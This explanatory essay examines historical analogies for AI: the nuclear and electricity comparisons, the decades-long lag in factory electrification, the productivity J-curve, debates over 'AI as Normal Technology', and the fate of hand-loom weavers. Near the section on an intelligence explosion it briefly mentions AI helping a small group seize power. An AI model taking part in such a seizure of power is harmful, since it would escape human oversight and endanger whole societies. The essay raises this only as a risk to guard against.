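# Historical analogies for rapid technological change: what past cases teach, how myths shape policy, and where comparisons mislead

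## What is a historical analogy, and what is it used for?

A historical analogy is an argument that a present case will behave like a past one, or that people should handle it in the same way, because the two share relevant features. Whenever a powerful new technology appears, the people who must make decisions about it have no record of its long-run effects, so they draw on the record of earlier technologies. The peace researcher Sophia Hatz notes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) that people have compared artificial intelligence (AI) to the invention of fire, nuclear fission, aviation, the internet and first contact with aliens.

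Some of these comparisons have reached legislators. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, was a precedent for regulating AI, as the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*. A government would probably pass different laws depending on which comparison it accepted.

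### Analogies and their neighbours

In a historical analogy, the past episode is the source case and the present one is the target case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* sets out the simplest form of the argument, in which the source and target share some known features and the source has a further feature Q, so the target plausibly has Q or something similar. The conclusion never follows with certainty.

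A disanalogy is a difference between source and target that weakens the inference. Some differences matter little. For example, electricity flows through copper wire and AI is software, but this hardly affects a claim about how fast firms reorganise around a new tool. If firms had to rebuild their premises for electricity but need not do so for AI, that would be a disanalogy, because rebuilding takes time. The economist John Maynard Keynes also set apart features of the source for which nobody yet knows whether the target has a counterpart, and there are many of these when the target is a young technology.

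History News Network's *How To Interpret Historical Analogies* distinguishes analogy from comparison. Setting COVID-19 beside the 1918 influenza is a comparison, since both are pandemics and the human body has hardly changed in a century. An analogy links different kinds of events, so people dispute it more.

A metaphor, such as an AI "race" or a genie out of its bottle, describes one thing in terms of another without presenting the comparison as an argument. In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Matthijs Maas reserves "analogy" in the strict sense for a comparison with a predictive or explanatory effect, though he then uses the two terms more or less interchangeably because people seem to process metaphors and analogies in similar ways. The distinction is useful in practice because a historian can dispute the claim that the United States and China will behave like the superpowers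 of the 1950s, whereas the word "race" implies a finishing line and a winner without anyone having argued that either exists.

A myth is a widely shared story that gives a new technology a ready-made plot and moral. Examples are Prometheus, whom the gods punished for bringing fire to humankind, and Babel, whose builders reached too high. The word does not imply that the story is false. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) quote the investor Marc Andreessen calling AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone", after the substance with which alchemists hoped to make gold. That comparison is not based on a past episode, so there is no record to check it against.

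A reference class is a set of comparable past cases used to find a base rate, the share of cases in which something happened. "Electricity took decades to change the economy, so AI will too" is an analogy, while "Most technologies of this breadth took decades, so AI probably will" appeals to a reference class. The political scientist Alexander George thought it dangerous to draw lessons from a single case, and a larger set does protect against being misled by one unusual case. But someone still has to judge which cases are similar enough to belong in the set. Part of the dispute over Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is about whether AI belongs with past technologies. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that the impacts of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes it continuous with earlier technologies.

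### The four steps

Benjamin Franklin's 1749 argument about lightning shows the whole procedure. He recalled a familiar case, the "electrical fluid" of laboratory experiments. He matched it to lightning by listing twelve features they shared, including the colour of the light, the crooked path, conduction by metals and the killing of animals. Points attracted the fluid, so he inferred that they would probably attract lightning too. Then he asked for a test, writing "Let the experiment be made." In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) describes much the same sequence as retrieval, mapping and evaluation, and counts drawing conclusions as part of mapping.

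People tend to recall cases that resemble the present one on the surface and miss cases that share its underlying structure. Gentner reports an experiment by Trench and Minervino (2015), who asked participants to compose a persuasive analogy for an invented situation. Each situation paralleled a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70 per cent of participants recalled and used the film, compared with 30 per cent when the surface resemblance was low. Experts are better at recalling structurally similar cases within their own field, but few people are expert in both a new technology and the history of old ones, so famous cases probably have an advantage over apt ones in public debate.

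An analogy matches relations more than objects. A chatbot and a dynamo have no parts in common, but they may share a pattern: a general resource gets cheaper, many industries find uses for it, and those industries have to reorganise before they see much benefit. Gentner writes that people prefer to match whole systems held together by cause and effect. They are right to, because counting resemblances doesn't show whether an analogy supports a conclusion. Even an exact formal match can be irrelevant, as in an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats. Among swans, "has the same colour as" obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments, but the fact that swans of one colour flock together gives no reason to expect congruent line segments to cluster. Philosophers have found no general rule for telling relevant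 matches from irrelevant ones, so the judgement requires knowledge of the particular cases.

In *Analogical Reasoning*, Gentner and Smith (2012) call the conclusion that someone carries over a candidate inference, a supposed fact about the target that completes the pattern in the source. For example, a person who thinks of an electric circuit as plumbing, and knows that a narrow pipe lets less water through, will expect a thin wire to carry less current. In policy debates, people often carry over both a forecast and a recommendation. The recommendation needs a further premise about which outcomes are worth having, which the history cannot supply.

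The last step is to check the inference, for which Gentner gives three criteria: the parts must correspond consistently, the inference must not contradict what people already know about the target, and if there is a goal, the inference should be relevant to it. Franklin could also test his analogy by experiment, because there would be more thunderstorms. Nobody can rerun the 1940s with AI in place of the bomb, so people have to look for disanalogies instead, for instance by listing similarities and differences side by side. War on the Rocks' *A Framework for Foresight* traces this staff routine to the Harvard scholars Richard Neustadt and Ernest May.

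### Electricity or the bomb

People who compare AI to electricity see it as a general-purpose technology, meaning that, like the electric dynamo, it is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions. They also think the benefits of both depend on what users do with them, and conclude that change will come slowly, through many separate decisions in firms and public offices. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides hosted by the World Bank, says the effects will unfold "over decades" and asks policymakers to promote diffusion and improve resilience, meaning the ability to adjust to unforeseen harms. According to a course page from Aalborg University, the Danish state can rely more on adapting its existing rules if AI is "normal", but may need entirely new institutions if AI is exceptional. If AI is treated as normal, the regulators of medicine,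 banking and transport would each regulate it fairly lightly in their own sector, and nobody would license the technology as a whole.

Comparing AI to the atomic bomb draws attention to different similarities. In both cases, the same knowledge serves peaceful and destructive ends, the worst outcome would strike whole societies, and rival states each fear that the other will get there first. These similarities seem to justify urgency, secrecy and international control. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She describes proposals for a government effort like the Manhattan Project (the secret wartime programme that built the bomb), for an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and for controls on advanced chips modelled on those for uranium and plutonium. Secret national projects are hard to combine with international control. Zaidi and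 Dafoe, whose study is among the 43, argue that secrecy can undermine the trust that cooperation needs.

So the two parties reach nearly opposite policies for the same technology, and neither need be mistaken about AI. It can be useful in every industry and also capable of catastrophic harm, and each party has focused on different features. Maas's survey includes framings of AI as both a "generally enabling technology" and a "critical strategic asset", and *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, in The Regulatory Review, reports his point that each such framing highlights some qualities and obscures others. Someone who thinks of AI as electricity can easily forget hostile states, while a comparison with the bomb can obscure everyday uses such as planning a hospital's operating lists.

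Agreeing on a source case doesn't settle which policy to adopt. In many countries electricity supply became a regulated monopoly, so someone who compares AI to the power grid, rather than to the factory motor, might propose that AI also have price controls and a duty to serve every customer.

A disanalogy, likewise, may weaken one conclusion but not another. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) accepts that AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences, but names the speed of diffusion as the key difference. Fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas an AI model spreads easily once somebody releases its weights, the numbers that make the model work. This difference is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to control AI by controlling materials, but it does not weaken the case for urgency and may strengthen it.

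### Predicting, choosing and persuading

People use historical analogies to predict what will happen, to choose what to do, and to persuade others. One sentence can serve all three purposes. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, call "AI is normal technology" a description, a prediction and a prescription.

Prediction is the most demanding use of an analogy, because whatever caused the outcome in the source case must also be at work in the target. A prediction can also be shown to be wrong, as when a forecast of change "over decades" is tested against figures on adoption and output.

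Leaders often reason from past cases when they decide what to do. Yuen Foong Khong studied the American decision to intervene in Vietnam, using interviews with senior officials and declassified documents, and argued that leaders use analogies to think through decisions, not just to justify them afterwards. In his account, as summarised in The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis*, an analogy helps a leader understand a new situation, evaluate it, and forecast where an action would lead. A leader can draw a poor analogy and still make a good decision. According to The New York Review of Books, Neustadt and May supported Harry Truman's initial decision to send American troops to South Korea in June 1950, but still gave it as an example of a president drawing false analogies from the past.

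Hatz's main finding is that an analogy can also inform a choice when the two cases differ a good deal. Some of the works she reviewed draw on nuclear history for a vocabulary to describe rivalry, some for warnings about schemes that failed, and some to make a radical proposal discussable. Between 1944 and 1951 influential people seriously considered placing dangerous nuclear activities under an international organisation, so a similar proposal for AI has at least a precedent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, an analogy can make a conclusion "plausible" in two senses. It may make the conclusion more probable, or it may show only that the idea deserves investigation. The nuclear precedent supports the claim that international control of AI is worth discussing, but gives very little support to the claim that it would work.

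When the aim is to persuade, a case that stirs the audience may work better than one that fits. History News Network cites the Bush administration's comparison of Saddam Hussein to Hitler in the months before the Iraq war. The administration also invoked the 1938 Munich agreement, in which Britain and France gave in to German demands. For anyone who accepted the comparison, war became a moral requirement. Speakers may also have a stake in the comparison they offer. When Altman recommended the IAEA as a precedent, he was describing a kind of body that might one day inspect his own company, so a listener could fairly ask which features of the agency he had in mind.

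### Why capability and adaptation keep different time

Much of the disagreement between those who invoke electricity and those who invoke the atomic bomb is about speed, and it helps to separate what a technology can do from what a society does about it. A capability gain is an increase in what the technology can do, as distinct from how widely people use it. For example, the spinning jenny of the 1760s lowered the cost of yarn, according to the IMF (2025). Adaptation means the changes a society makes in its work, law, institutions and habits to adjust to such a gain. The International Telegraph Union, for instance, was founded in Paris in 1865 because telegraphy required agreements across borders. The diffusion lag is the time between a technology's first use and its wide, productive use. Factories began to install electric power in the late nineteenth century, but the large gains in productivity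 came decades later. A focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that puts a problem on the political agenda. The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 did this for atomic weapons, although Röhrlich considers it too simple to say that the shock convinced world leaders to stop the weapons' spread.

A single workshop or laboratory can produce a capability gain, but adapting to it requires many people to act, often in concert. In a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from capability to adaptation into four stages: a model gains an ability, a company builds a product around it, users learn to work with the product, and organisations and laws change. Each stage has its own speed limit. Users' habits change slowly but fairly predictably, while institutional reform can stall for decades. The guide gives the example of air traffic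 control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the evident drawbacks. In their view, better models do not remove such obstacles, so they do not treat a new model, whether disappointing or brilliant, as evidence about how fast society will change.

A long lag can also mislead people about the direction of change, because the early effects of a technology may be the opposite of the later ones. Cheap machine-spun yarn at first increased demand for weavers, and their wages rose. Machines for weaving came later, and by the time Friedrich Engels described Manchester in the 1840s, hand-loom weavers were working 18-hour days for collapsing pay.

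Narayanan and Kapoor start from the premise that benefits and risks arise when people deploy a technology, not when they develop it, which leaves time to intervene. The atomic bomb is a hard case for anyone who expects deployment to be slow. American scientists tested the first device in July 1945, and the United States destroyed two cities with the weapon in August. The technology didn't have to spread first, because one state with a few bombs was enough. Adaptation took much longer, and the IAEA was not founded until 1957. Anyone who argues from either case to AI has to say how many people must adopt the technology before the effect in question occurs, since a rise in national productivity needs millions of users and an attack on a power grid may need only one.

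## Why did earlier technologies take decades to change the economy, and is AI faster?

People who expect AI to change the economy slowly usually point to electricity. Thomas Edison's Pearl Street Station in New York, the first commercial central power station in the United States, began supplying customers in September 1882 (U.S. Census Bureau, *History and the Census*), but American factories did not see a large rise in productivity until the 1920s. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used this gap of about forty years to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity by the late 1980s, and economists now apply his argument to AI.

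### How factories went from steam to electricity

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how this arrangement limited the factory's layout and operation. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work called for a different order. All the shafts turned all day, even when workers were using only a few machines, and a fault in the engine could stop the whole factory. Belts passed between floors through holes that let fire spread. A large plant might have thousands of feet of shafting and belts, which the machine operators had to oil and align.

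Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. The early motors had less than one horsepower and could do little. Frank Sprague, a former Edison employee, introduced larger ones in 1885. Clothing makers, textile mills and printers were among the first to buy them, because they needed clean and steady power. They replaced the steam engine with a motor but kept the shafts and belts. At the Ponemah textile mill in Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms.

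Devine explains why this choice, which looks short-sighted now, made sense to the owners. They already had the shafts and knew the shafts' faults, and they had to change only the power source. Engineers in the early 1890s thought of electricity as a way to bring power to a factory from a distant river or coal depot, and had not yet thought of using it to distribute power inside the building.

By the later 1890s, some manufacturers were dividing their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft, an arrangement called group drive. The last step was unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. David and Wright (1999) argue in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that group drive remained popular until the 1920s, when firms were building new plants and could switch. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could have lighter walls and a single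 storey. Managers could place machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through faster and with less back-tracking. They could also alter one department without shutting down the others. These advantages went well beyond saving fuel, and a firm that only replaced its engine with a motor got few of them.

By David's figures, electric light reached only 3 per cent of American homes in 1899, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery. Both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50 per cent. In 1940 census-takers found electric light in 78.7 per cent of occupied homes.

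The table shows the record for American factories by decade. The shares are the capacity of electric motors, from Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, divided by Devine's totals for all mechanical drive. The two productivity columns are the economist John Kendrick's figures, as reproduced by Devine.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
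|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 126.8 | 77.5 |
| 1899 | 5% | 146.2 | 69.9 |
| 1909 | 25% | 166.5 | 59.4 |
| 1919 | 53% | 186.6 | 48.9 |
| 1929 | 78% | 321.5 | 74.5 |

In 1919 electric motors already supplied more than half of the power that drove factory machinery, yet output per unit of capital was lower than in any other year in the table. Firms often added motors to their existing equipment, and paying for both systems is probably part of the reason. Output per hour rose by 72 per cent over the next ten years, compared with 12 per cent over the previous ten.

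### What caused the delay, and what ended it

Factory owners had water- and steam-powered plants that still worked, and it didn't pay to scrap them, so new methods spread only as fast as firms put up new buildings. David adds that few architects and engineers knew how to design an electric factory, and that they learned from one site to the next. Electricity was also expensive. David and Wright date the real fall in its price to the years after 1914–17, when large regional utilities, which had escaped regulation by town governments, built bigger stations and longer lines. Atack and Bateman's figures fit this account, since factories generated most of the electricity for their motors in 1914 but bought most of it by 1919.

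David and Wright measure the surge by total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. In American manufacturing, this grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, so a few lucky inventions cannot explain it. David found that growth in motor capacity could account statistically for about half of the acceleration.

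Much of the rest probably came from outside the technology. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully and kept workers longer, which suited electric plants because one unreliable worker could disrupt the whole flow of production. David and Wright describe the 1920s as a time when two largely independent developments came together, one in technology and one in the labour market.

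British factories show how much the result depended on the second stream. Parliament did not set up the Central Electricity Board until 1926, and engineers built most of the national grid between 1929 and 1933. But a follower can copy a finished design without repeating the pioneer's mistakes, and by the end of the 1930s British manufacturing was about as electrified as American manufacturing. Even so, total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9 per cent a year between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6 per cent before 1914. David and Wright suggest that schooling was one reason. American employers could recruit high-school graduates, who could read instructions and adjust to new routines, while in Britain apprenticeship was declining and nothing had replaced it.

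The United States, as the pioneer, took forty years, but followers took less time, and countries with similar machinery got quite different gains from it. The American record therefore does not establish that a general-purpose technology takes forty years.

### The computer paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Firms had been buying computers for years while productivity growth slowed. Paul David replied that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of dynamos.

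Part of his answer was that computers were still less common than they seemed. David and Wright report that computers provided only 0.56 per cent of the services that American businesses got from their durable equipment in 1979, 4.9 per cent in 1985 and 13.8 per cent in 1990. By their estimate, computers had spread about as far through the American economy by the late 1980s as electricity had through its factories at the start of the century, so Solow was looking for the payoff some twenty years before the precedent suggested it would come.

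The payoff came in the 1990s, after David had published his analogy, which is the best evidence that the analogy was a good one. Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, credits the electricity case with helping economists understand and predict the delayed return on information technology, but complains that commentators on AI rely on it too much. He wants them to give equal weight to the great boom after the Second World War, which no radical new technology drove, and to the computer boom, which faded after about ten years. Someone who knew only about electrification would have expected the computer boom to last longer.

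David and Wright had warned about this in 1999. They thought history could fairly show that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a surge must eventually arrive or would follow the dynamo's path, because that depended on private and public decisions not yet made. David also listed differences between the two technologies, one of which is important for AI. A steam-driven mill wears out, so its owner eventually has to rebuild and may as well rebuild for electricity. A firm's records, reporting lines and procedures do not wear out in the same way. They can outlive several generations of computers, and the firm never reaches a point where it has to redesign them.

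### How long do technologies take to arrive?

Two cases are a small basis for a forecast, but economists have measured many more. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries to estimate that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. The lag varied a great deal between countries and technologies, and it was shorter for newer technologies.

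Comin and Hobijn's number is an estimate of how long a technology takes to reach a country after its invention, often somewhere else, whereas David asked how long a country takes to use it widely and well once it is there. The United States had central power stations almost as soon as any country, but its factories took four decades to benefit. Comin and Hobijn's average also covers 166 countries, many of which were poor or under colonial rule for much of the period.

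The 45-year figure is therefore a poor guide to how soon an American or British firm will profit from AI. The downward trend is more useful because it suggests that AI will reach most countries much faster than the telegraph or the railway did. But it doesn't show that the second stage, in which organisations restructure, has shortened by as much.

### The productivity J-curve

Some of the delay may be an error of measurement. Economists cannot observe productivity directly, so they calculate it as what remains after they have accounted for inputs:

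productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share of income × labour growth)

For example, if output grows by 3 per cent, capital by 4 per cent and hours worked by 1 per cent, and capital receives 30 per cent of income, then productivity growth is 3 − 1.2 − 0.7, or 1.1 per cent. This calculation is right only if statisticians have counted all the output and capital. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that a new general-purpose technology causes statisticians to miss some of both. Firms that adopt one have to redesign processes, train staff and develop new products. These are investments, since they cost money now and bring benefits later, but they seldom appear on a balance sheet.

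Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes goods worth one unit a year, and it gets access to a new technology at negligible cost. For a year it takes ten workers off production to redesign its procedures and train the others, so it sells 90 units instead of 100. Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent. But those ten workers have produced a new way of working that cost 10 units, and the accounts would include it if it were a machine. The following year everyone returns to production and the firm sells 105 units, so measured productivity rises by almost 17 per cent. Part of that rise is the return on the uncounted asset. If the firm needs 3 units a year to cover the asset's depreciation and the cost of the money tied up in it, the real gain in efficiency since the beginning is about 2 per cent.

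| | Before | During the redesign | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods sold | 100 | 90 | 105 |
| New procedures produced (at cost) | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Labour used | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Services of the hidden asset | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Productivity as officially measured | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| Productivity with the hidden investment counted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 |

Official figures are too low while firms are building the hidden asset and too high once they are using it. Plotted over time, the error dips and then rises in a J shape. It disappears in the long run, when investment and the stock of hidden assets stabilize.

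Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the stock market to estimate the value of assets that nobody records, such as a firm's procedures and skills. If investors value a firm at more than the cost of replacing its buildings and equipment, the difference may be what they think these unrecorded assets are worth. Using this method, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the level of US productivity was 11.3 per cent above the official measure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. Most of the effect came from software, and the effects they found for AI were "small but growing".

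The method assumes that share prices are about right. If investors are too optimistic about a technology, the method will count their optimism as hidden capital, and Krugman wrote in June 2026 that there was much room for debate about whether the rush to build data centres was a bubble. The J-curve also has a weakness as a forecast, because productivity will look poor in the early years whether a technology is about to transform the economy or will turn out to be a disappointment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention the possibility of disappointment, citing the economist Robert Gordon's doubts about the promise of current technology.

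### AI as normal technology

In "AI as Normal Technology," Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow the older pattern. Some readers took "normal" to mean unimportant, but Narayanan and Kapoor count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

Narayanan's slides follow one example from a model's ability to its wider effects. A language model is the capability, and an AI code editor is a product built from it. Individuals who make simple apps for themselves are early adopters. In the final stage, adaptation, software becomes personal to each user, which requires companies to rethink what they buy. The publisher Tim O'Reilly, recounting a conversation with Narayanan, gives the example of enterprise software, the programs companies use to run their operations. On this view, changing what such software is for would take decades.

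The slides also describe a "big gap between models and products", because tests of a model don't show whether a product built on it will be useful. Kapoor and Narayanan have since tried to measure part of that gap. They and their coauthors want developers of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, to measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). An agent that is right nine times out of ten helps a clerk who checks every answer. But the firm still has to employ someone to check until it knows which answers are likely to be wrong, and most of the saving may depend on not needing that person.

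Offices may resemble the electric factories of the 1920s in this respect. Factories were more productive when materials flowed continuously from one machine to the next, but a single failure did more damage, so managers highly valued steady workers. A firm that redesigns its work around AI agents will similarly need those agents to be reliable.

One critic of the essay, oliviahelens, objects that gradual impacts would not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. This seems right, because slow diffusion is only one of the features that AI might share with electricity. The objection weakens the essay's forecast less, because the forecast depends only on slow diffusion. oliviahelens also thinks the essay's policy conclusions may be correct, but for nearly the opposite reason, that AI is abnormal and the United States and its allies therefore cannot risk slowing down their defences.

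There is also disagreement about where progress comes from. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, contrasts it with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence emerges in a relatively isolated research laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think progress comes from repeated feedback between research and real-world use. If they are right, slow adoption also slows the technology's development, because developers have to wait for users to show them what fails. But capability could advance far ahead of use if laboratories can improve their systems without customers. The history of the dynamo supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since motors and factory layouts improved together over decades of trial. However, the comparison may mislead because AI might be able to do research that improves AI, which the dynamo could not do for itself.

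### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) start from the possibility that AI will do research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they ask the reader to imagine that all the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 had been made in the ten years after 1925. Physicists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926 and tested a bomb about 200 days later. Astronauts would have walked on the Moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a different and much riskier course.

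MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that technology would speed up while people still thought, argued and learned at their usual pace and many institutions kept their fixed schedules. If everything sped up equally, including thought and conversation, the same events would merely happen sooner. To picture the mismatch, they also suggest imagining that technology advanced as it really did over the century but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

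They believe something like this is likely, based on growth rates. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5 per cent a year. For AI, they multiply two trends. The computing power available to run models has been growing by about 2.5 times a year, and the amount of work each unit of computing can do has been growing by about 10 times. Together, these trends would let developers run 25 times as many equally capable systems each year. This makes little difference to the total now, because AI does only a small part of the world's research. But if the trends last until AI research effort matches human effort, with each counted as 100, then a year later human effort would be about 104 and AI effort 2,500, and the total would have grown thirteenfold.

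For a century of technology to arrive in a decade, the trends must continue long enough, and more research effort must produce proportionally more discovery. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the largest training runs can grow roughly another 10,000-fold before they meet constraints such as the supply of power. They also accept that progress would be uneven. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology could speed up a great deal, while drug development and high-energy physics would have to wait for slow or expensive experiments. The second condition is more doubtful, because thirteen times as many researchers would not shorten a five-year clinical trial, and nobody has observed what happens when research effort grows that fast.

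David's history has little bearing on either condition, because it is evidence about the time between an invention and its productive use, while MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly make a claim about the rate of invention. Laboratories could produce a century's worth of discoveries by 2040 while most firms and hospitals were still putting the first few years' worth to use.

Both sides also agree that institutions are slow. Narayanan and Kapoor find this reassuring because it leaves time to intervene, but MacAskill and Moorhouse see it as the source of the danger. They argue that some uses of new technology, such as building new weapons or helping a small group seize power with AI, will take effect without passing through institutions at all. They therefore want governments to start designing institutions now and to remove the bureaucratic obstacles that would keep officials from using advanced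 AI when they need it.

### Is AI faster?

Whether AI is faster depends on whether one means capability, adoption or productivity, and the evidence is strongest for capability. In late 2022, processing a million tokens (words or pieces of words) with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20. By March 2025, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, a better and faster model cost about $0.04, a 500-fold fall in less than three years. American manufacturers waited for cheap power for more than thirty years after the Pearl Street power station opened. Expensive power was one of the main reasons electricity took so long to change the economy, so an important part of the analogy fails. Part of it still holds, because firms tend to want models close to the best available, and the price of those may not fall in the same way.

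Adoption is probably faster too. Someone with a phone can start using a chatbot in a minute, whereas a household in 1900 had to wait for a utility to lay a cable in its street. Comin and Hobijn's downward trend also supports this. But adoption is hard to measure, because a company whose staff sometimes draft emails with AI will give the same answer to a survey about whether it uses AI as one that has reorganised its whole claims department around it. In 1919, American factories were more than halfway through electrification by a count of motors, but nearly all of the productivity surge was still to come. Rapid growth in the number of users is therefore weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect the delay to come at a later stage.

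Whether AI will raise productivity sooner than electricity did is much less certain. "Nobody knows how it will affect the economy", Krugman wrote in June 2026. The wait could be shorter because a firm can rewrite a procedure without constructing a building, and it may be able to use AI to plan the change, whereas an electric motor could not help design a factory. But agents are unreliable, and, as David pointed out, procedures never wear out, so firms can keep using old ones indefinitely. New firms will probably benefit first because they have no old procedures to replace, much as the best electric factories appeared where firms were putting up new buildings.

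National statistics may be slow to show whether AI is raising productivity, because of the J-curve, but David's work on the 1920s suggests an earlier test. He compared industries and found that productivity had accelerated most where firms had installed the most motor capacity. Economists could similarly compare industries by how far they have reorganised their work around AI, though this is harder to measure than whether they use it. If productivity is growing faster in the industries that have reorganised most, AI has begun to raise it, even if the national figures are still flat. If those industries are no more productive than the rest, slow reorganisation no longer explains the lack of gains. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument needs a different test. They expect discoveries to multiply as AI research effort does, which should show first in fields such as mathematics, where nobody has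 to wait for an experiment.

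## What happened to workers whose skills machines replaced?

A country can grow richer from new machines while the workers they replace grow poorer. The best-documented example is the British textile industry between about 1780 and 1840. The word "Luddite", now used for people who oppose technology, comes from the industry's machine breakers, and its hand-loom weavers are the standard cautionary example of what automation can do to wages.

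### What the Luddites wanted

The Luddites were mostly skilled textile workers in the Midlands and North of England who broke machines between March 1811 and April 1817. They named themselves after Ned Ludd, an imaginary leader. Binfield (2004), in *Writings of the Luddites*, rejects the popular view that they hated technology as such, and their grievances were specific.

In Nottinghamshire the framework knitters, who made stockings, objected to wide frames. Employers used these to make cheap material to be cut and sewn into stockings, instead of knitting each stocking in one piece. The knitters also objected to "colts", workers who had not completed the seven-year apprenticeship that the law required. In Yorkshire the croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds, were losing work to the shearing frame. They also faced the gig mill, a machine that raised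 the nap of the cloth and that Parliament had banned in the sixteenth century. Around Manchester, the targets included steam-powered looms.

Many Luddites therefore wanted the authorities to enforce existing rules. In a declaration of January 1812, reproduced in the Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts*, the framework knitters claimed that a charter from Charles II allowed them to destroy frames that made goods "in a fraudulent and deceitful manner". They also wanted new protections, including minimum wages, according to Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*. In December 1811 the knitters had tried to negotiate with their employers, partly through the Nottingham newspapers, but failed to get their old rates back. Strikes were hard to organise among scattered workshops, and the historian Eric Hobsbawm called machine breaking "collective bargaining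 by riot".

Machines were only part of the trouble. The government had barred trade with Napoleonic France and its allies, which closed foreign markets to British cloth, and food was expensive. Binfield points out that the Luddite movement faded after the government lifted the trade restrictions, food prices eased and some employers made concessions, and he concludes that machinery was not the main cause of the anger. The movement's decline is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the government also sent in soldiers and spies, who might have ended the movement anyway.

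### Why the hand-loom weavers' pay collapsed

*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) brings together figures on weavers' wages and numbers. In the early eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, with power-assisted machines, it took 300. Cheap yarn set off a boom in hand weaving between 1780 and 1800, when a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings for a four-day week. Thousands of people, including many former spinners, took up weaving, which was easy to learn and could be done at home with little equipment.

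In 1806 the cotton industry had 184,000 hand-loom weavers, who earned about 240 old pence (20 shillings) a week, twice as much as workers in cotton factories. By 1820 it had 240,000, and they earned 99 pence, about a fifth less than the factory workers. A parliamentary committee later calculated how many pounds of food a weaver's weekly income would buy, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The figure fell from 281 pounds in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–25.

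Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the collapse in handloom weavers' earnings mainly to the power loom, but its timing explains only part of the fall. Earnings began to fall around 1800, when a power loom was hardly faster than a hand loom. Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820. The early fall probably owed more to wartime disruption of trade and to growth in the number of weavers, which had more than doubled since 1788. The power loom's main effect came later, when it removed any chance that earnings would recover. By the mid-1820s a boy minding two power looms could do up to fifteen times as much work as a weaver at home, and by 1833 Britain had at least 100,000 power looms.

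There were still between 200,000 and 250,000 hand-loom weavers in the early 1830s, even though the trade paid badly and many seem to have worked 14 to 16 hours a day. Some valued their independence. The historian E. P. Thompson described weaving families who worked together, ate when they chose and talked or sang at the loom. To them, going into a mill meant becoming a "hand". But most weavers had few alternatives. Cotton factories employed only about 11,000 people in weaving in 1820, many of them women and children, whom owners could pay less and control more easily. Spinning was already mechanised, and no other industry in Lancashire was growing fast enough to employ the rest.

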